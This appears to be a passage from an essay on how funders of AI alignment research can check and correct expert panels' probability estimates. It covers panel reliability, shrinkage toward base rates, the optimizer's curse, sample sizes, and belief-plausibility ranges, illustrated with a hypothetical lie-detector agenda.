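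Heyard and colleagues also measured agreement between members of five Swiss fellowship panels. The reliability of the scores ranged from 0.31 in science and engineering to 0.50 in biology, where 1 would mean that scores differed only because proposals did. The humanities panel had 14 assessors and a reliability of 0.33. If their errors were independent, their average score would have a reliability of about 0.87. Agreement between the Finnish panels was far lower. The two studies used different measures and covered different funders, but the gap suggests that members of a panel share errors that a second panel doesn't, and that these errors can be detected only by using a second panel.

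Two panels could still agree because alignment researchers share the same opinions. To reduce this risk, the lie detector's funder could recruit the second panel mainly from computer security.

### Changing the base rate and hiding the name

For Gate 2, the funder had two candidate base rates, 28% from drug trials and 70% from laboratory findings. She could give half the panel the 28% rate and the other half the 70% rate, with the rest of the file unchanged. Suppose the first half answers 33% and the second half 54%. The answers differ by 21 points and the base rates by 42, so the estimate moves by half a point for each point of change in the base rate.

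That isn't necessarily a mistake, since panelists who think the specific evidence is weak should stay close to the base rate. But if the figure were 90%, the funder would know that her choice of reference class had almost entirely determined the panel's answer before it met. She could then save time by debating the reference class instead.

In a third comparison, the funder removes the names of the agenda and its laboratory for half the panel, as with the simulated panel whose estimate fell by nine points. In a small field, many panelists will still guess the team, so the funder should ask them afterwards whether they did. A gap between the halves means that part of the estimate is a base rate for that laboratory. The name can still be relevant, since some laboratories probably do succeed more often, but the panelists should be able to say which past projects the base rate rests on.

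### Checking whether the estimate can change the decision

A funder doesn't need to know how good an estimate is if every defensible value leads to the same choice. Anterola and colleagues applied this reasoning to cyberattacks, estimating that public access to a highly capable model would cause about $68 billion of extra harm a year. The figure scales with total damage from cybercrime, which could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they say several other inputs are their own guesses.

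They therefore made a strong claim only about public access, where harm stayed above their $1 billion reference level across the whole range for cybercrime damage. Removing all the harm from common attacks such as phishing would still leave $18 billion at their central figure, or about $3.7 billion at the lowest. They drew no firm conclusion about whether access limited to vetted users would be acceptable, because the answer depended on the inputs. They did not vary every guess at once, so even the public access result is less secure than it looks.

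The lie detector's funder can do the same with Gate 3. She can keep her estimates for the other gates, calculate the lowest Gate 3 pass rate at which the agenda would be worth funding, and compare it with the five panelists' averages of 1%, 10%, 33%, 60% and 70%.

| Value of success, in person-years | Lowest pass rate worth funding | Panelists whose estimate favours funding |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 0 of 5 |
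| 400 | 32% | 3 of 5 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 3 of 5 |
| 5,000 | 2.5% | 4 of 5 |

If success is worth only 100 person-years, funding wouldn't be justified even if the detector were certain to survive the attacks, so a panel on Gate 3 would be a waste. At 400 person-years, the decision is so close that replacing the 30% in the funder's original model with the panel's 35% would change it from no to yes, although nobody could defend a difference of five points.

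### How much of an estimate to keep

Statisticians have a standard way to combine a noisy estimate with the average for its class. They move the estimate towards the average, which they call shrinkage, and keep only a share of the original difference. If true probabilities vary between agendas with standard deviation τ, and the panel's errors have standard deviation s, that share is

b = τ²/(τ² + s²)

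Suppose agendas pass a certain gate 15% of the time on average, τ is 0.10 and s is 0.20. Then b is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or one fifth. If the panel says 0.50, the funder should use

0.15 + 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.15) = 0.22

The adjustment is so large because an answer of 0.50 can come from an unusually good agenda or from an unusually large error, and large errors are much more common than agendas that good. The panel has also reduced the funder's uncertainty very little. The standard deviation of her estimate falls from 0.10 to 0.089. (The formula assumes bell-shaped distributions, which are a rough fit for probabilities near zero. Working with log-odds would be better there.)

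The share b is a fairly direct answer to the sceptic. If it is zero, the panel has added nothing to the prior, and if it is one, the funder can ignore the prior. If two equally good panels with independent errors judge the same set of agendas, the correlation between their estimates equals b. The funder can therefore use a second panel to estimate how much of the first panel's opinion to keep, before any outcomes are known. Because panels usually share some errors, the correlation is more likely to overstate b than to understate it.

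Drug companies can instead estimate b from outcomes, by comparing the variation in realised profits with the variation in the forecasts. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *Product Development* (2019), Gary Summers put the share of real information in profit forecasts made just after Phase 2 at 20–33%. Those forecasters had trial data on the drug and a long industry record, so a b of one fifth for an alignment panel is not especially harsh.

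The funder still has to supply the class average and the spread between agendas (τ), and neither is easy to defend. The panel's 0.50 becomes 0.22 if τ is 0.10, but 0.17 if τ is 0.05 and 0.33 if τ is 0.20. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post about this kind of correction, worried that the correction might simply hide old mistakes in the prior. That worry is fair, and anyone who reports the 0.22 should explain that it comes mostly from the class average.

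### Why the best-looking agenda disappoints

Shrinkage matters most when the funder compares many agendas and picks the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option will be worse than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate if that estimate is too high.

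Suppose three drug projects are each worth $100 million, and estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $75 million. Summers calculated that the highest of the three estimates will be $163 million on average. The excess is about 0.85 standard deviations, and with 30 equally valuable projects it would be about two. Summers's simulations suggest that companies overvalue the drugs they move into Phase 3 by 25–45% for this reason, even without wishful thinking.

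The effect is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. In a *Correction* (2007), Smith and Winkler gave new figures for three options after finding an error in their simulation. If the true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the option with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.54 standard deviations (originally published as 0.22) and is truly the best option 73% of the time. If the true values are three standard deviations apart, the shortfall is 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time.

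Alignment agendas are probably closer to the bad end of that range. With τ at 0.10 and s at 0.20, the highest of ten estimates will average about 0.49, but that agenda's true chance will average only about 0.22. Shrinking every estimate before choosing removes the gap, so the funder doesn't need a further correction for having chosen the highest. The panel is still useful, since an agenda chosen at random would have an average chance of 0.15. A funder who knew the true chances would choose one that averaged about 0.30.

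*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper about randomised experiments, distinguishes several meanings of this "winner's curse" and suggests that no single correction will suit them all. The funder has two different problems. The winning agenda falls 27 points short of its estimate, and she loses 8 or 9 points by missing the best agenda. Shrinkage fixes the first problem, but when all the estimates are equally noisy, it doesn't reduce the second because it leaves their order unchanged.

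It can change the order when some estimates are noisier than others. In this invented example, one panel judged a new theory from little evidence, another judged a monitoring tool after several experiments, and nobody has examined the third agenda.

| Agenda | Panel's estimate | Standard deviation of error | Share kept | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New theory | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
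| Monitoring tool | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| Unexamined | – | – | – | 0.15 |

The monitoring tool is the better bet, although the theory looks much better at first. AI researchers face the same problem when they test many versions of something and keep the best. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on improving prompts automatically, uses this formula because its measured gain of 29.4% came from repeatedly keeping the highest-scoring version.

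Shrinkage doesn't remove an error that all the estimates share. If the panel is ten points too optimistic about every agenda, moving each estimate towards the panel's own average still leaves the estimates ten points too high on average. The class average has to come from a source other than the panel's estimates, such as the scored agendas or another field.

### How many outcomes would settle it

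Outcomes are the only real test of whether a panel's probabilities are right, but the test is slow. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) points out that forecasters give probabilities, but the outcomes are only ever yes or no.

Suppose the base rate for a gate is 0.2 and a panel says 0.4 for a certain group of agendas. The funder wants a test that wrongly rejects a true rate of 0.2 only 5% of the time, and detects a true rate of 0.4 in 80% of cases. The number of outcomes she needs is

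((1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6))/(0.4 − 0.2))² ≈ 36

If the base rate is also unknown, comparing two groups of agendas takes about 82 agendas in each group. Telling a 70% rate from a 60% rate takes about 180 outcomes.

With the lie detector's numbers, only 24% of agendas reach Gate 3, so getting 36 results there would require about 150 agendas at the start, more than twice as many as the field has. The calculation also assumes that the outcomes are independent. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of even 0.03, perhaps because all the detectors face the same new models, no number of agendas would provide as much information as 36 independent ones.

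The funder doesn't have to wait for a significant result, though. Suppose she starts out thinking the chance of a pass is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4. Each pass doubles the odds in favour of 0.4, and each failure multiplies the odds in favour of 0.2 by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. After two passes in ten attempts, the odds are about 2.5 to 1 in favour of 0.2. That falls well short of proof, but it could easily change which agenda she funds next.

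She tests her panelists on questions about forthcoming experiments, which supply outcomes faster, and language models could write many more of these questions. Bosse and colleagues had language models write 1,499 forecasting questions in under a week and settle them a few months later. They estimate that about 96% of the questions were clear enough to settle and that the models settled about 95% correctly. Most of the questions were about politics, markets and the courts, but a funder could use the same method for alignment. With several hundred results a year, she would soon know whether her panelists beat the base rate on such short-term questions.

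### A single number, a range or a ranking

A single number is the easiest form of estimate to multiply, score and act on, but 0.22 looks the same whether it comes from 200 past cases or from a guess about the class average.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes reporting the evidence for and against an outcome separately. In Lohn's example, someone has seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Only one face certainly has a star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four faces could have one, so its Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two is ignorance, which can't be seen from a single probability.

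For a gate, a panelist might put 0.1 on evidence that the detector will pass, 0.4 on evidence that it won't, and 0.5 on not knowing. That gives a Belief of 10% and a Plausibility of 60%. These figures can help show where people disagree. Lohn notes that two groups that put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and 25% could have the same Belief in it and differ only in how much evidence they see against it.

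However, anyone who has to act still needs a prior. To get a probability of 1/3 for the star, Lohn assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. Someone who gives each hidden face an even chance of a star would say 5/12. Combining experts' views requires further choices. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% sure of a catastrophe. If both leave the rest unassigned, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If both assign the rest to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both measures, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming.

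Imprecise probability is a related idea, in which a person holds a range of probabilities instead of picking one. This is hard to use for a pipeline because ranges widen quickly when multiplied. If the four gates have ranges of 0.4–0.8, 0.2–0.6, 0.1–0.5 and 0.3–0.7, the agenda's chance of success is between 0.24% and 17%. With success worth 400 person-years, the funder could expect anything from a loss of about 10 person-years to a gain of about 47. That range reflects her uncertainty honestly, but she can't use it alone to decide whether to fund the agenda. If she always judged by the low end, she would reject almost every ambitious agenda. Wide ranges are also hard to score, since hardly any outcome could count against them.

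Ranking requires less of the panel, and shared optimism cancels out. Heyard and colleagues rank proposals by expected rank, which is one plus the sum of the probabilities that each other proposal is better. In the example of three agendas, there is a 31% chance that the new theory is better than the monitoring tool and a 14% chance that the unexamined agenda is. The tool's expected rank is therefore 1.45, compared with 1.99 for the theory and 2.56 for the unexamined agenda. These expected ranks are much closer together than ranks of 1, 2 and 3.

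Heyard and colleagues then put a range around each expected rank and draw lots among the proposals whose ranges overlap the funding line. They chose 50% ranges instead of wider ones to keep the lotteries small, and call this a political choice. Choosing among these proposals without a lottery would treat tiny score differences as meaningful. They cite a calculation that reliably comparing closely matched proposals would take at least 100 reviewers per proposal.

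A ranking is enough for choosing among similar agendas, but the funder can't multiply ranks across gates. To decide how much to spend, she needs the shrunken estimate, its range and the class average. If she drew lots between near-ties, the agendas she funded would be a fair sample of the whole group, and she could later use their results to check whether the ones her panel had rated higher did any better.
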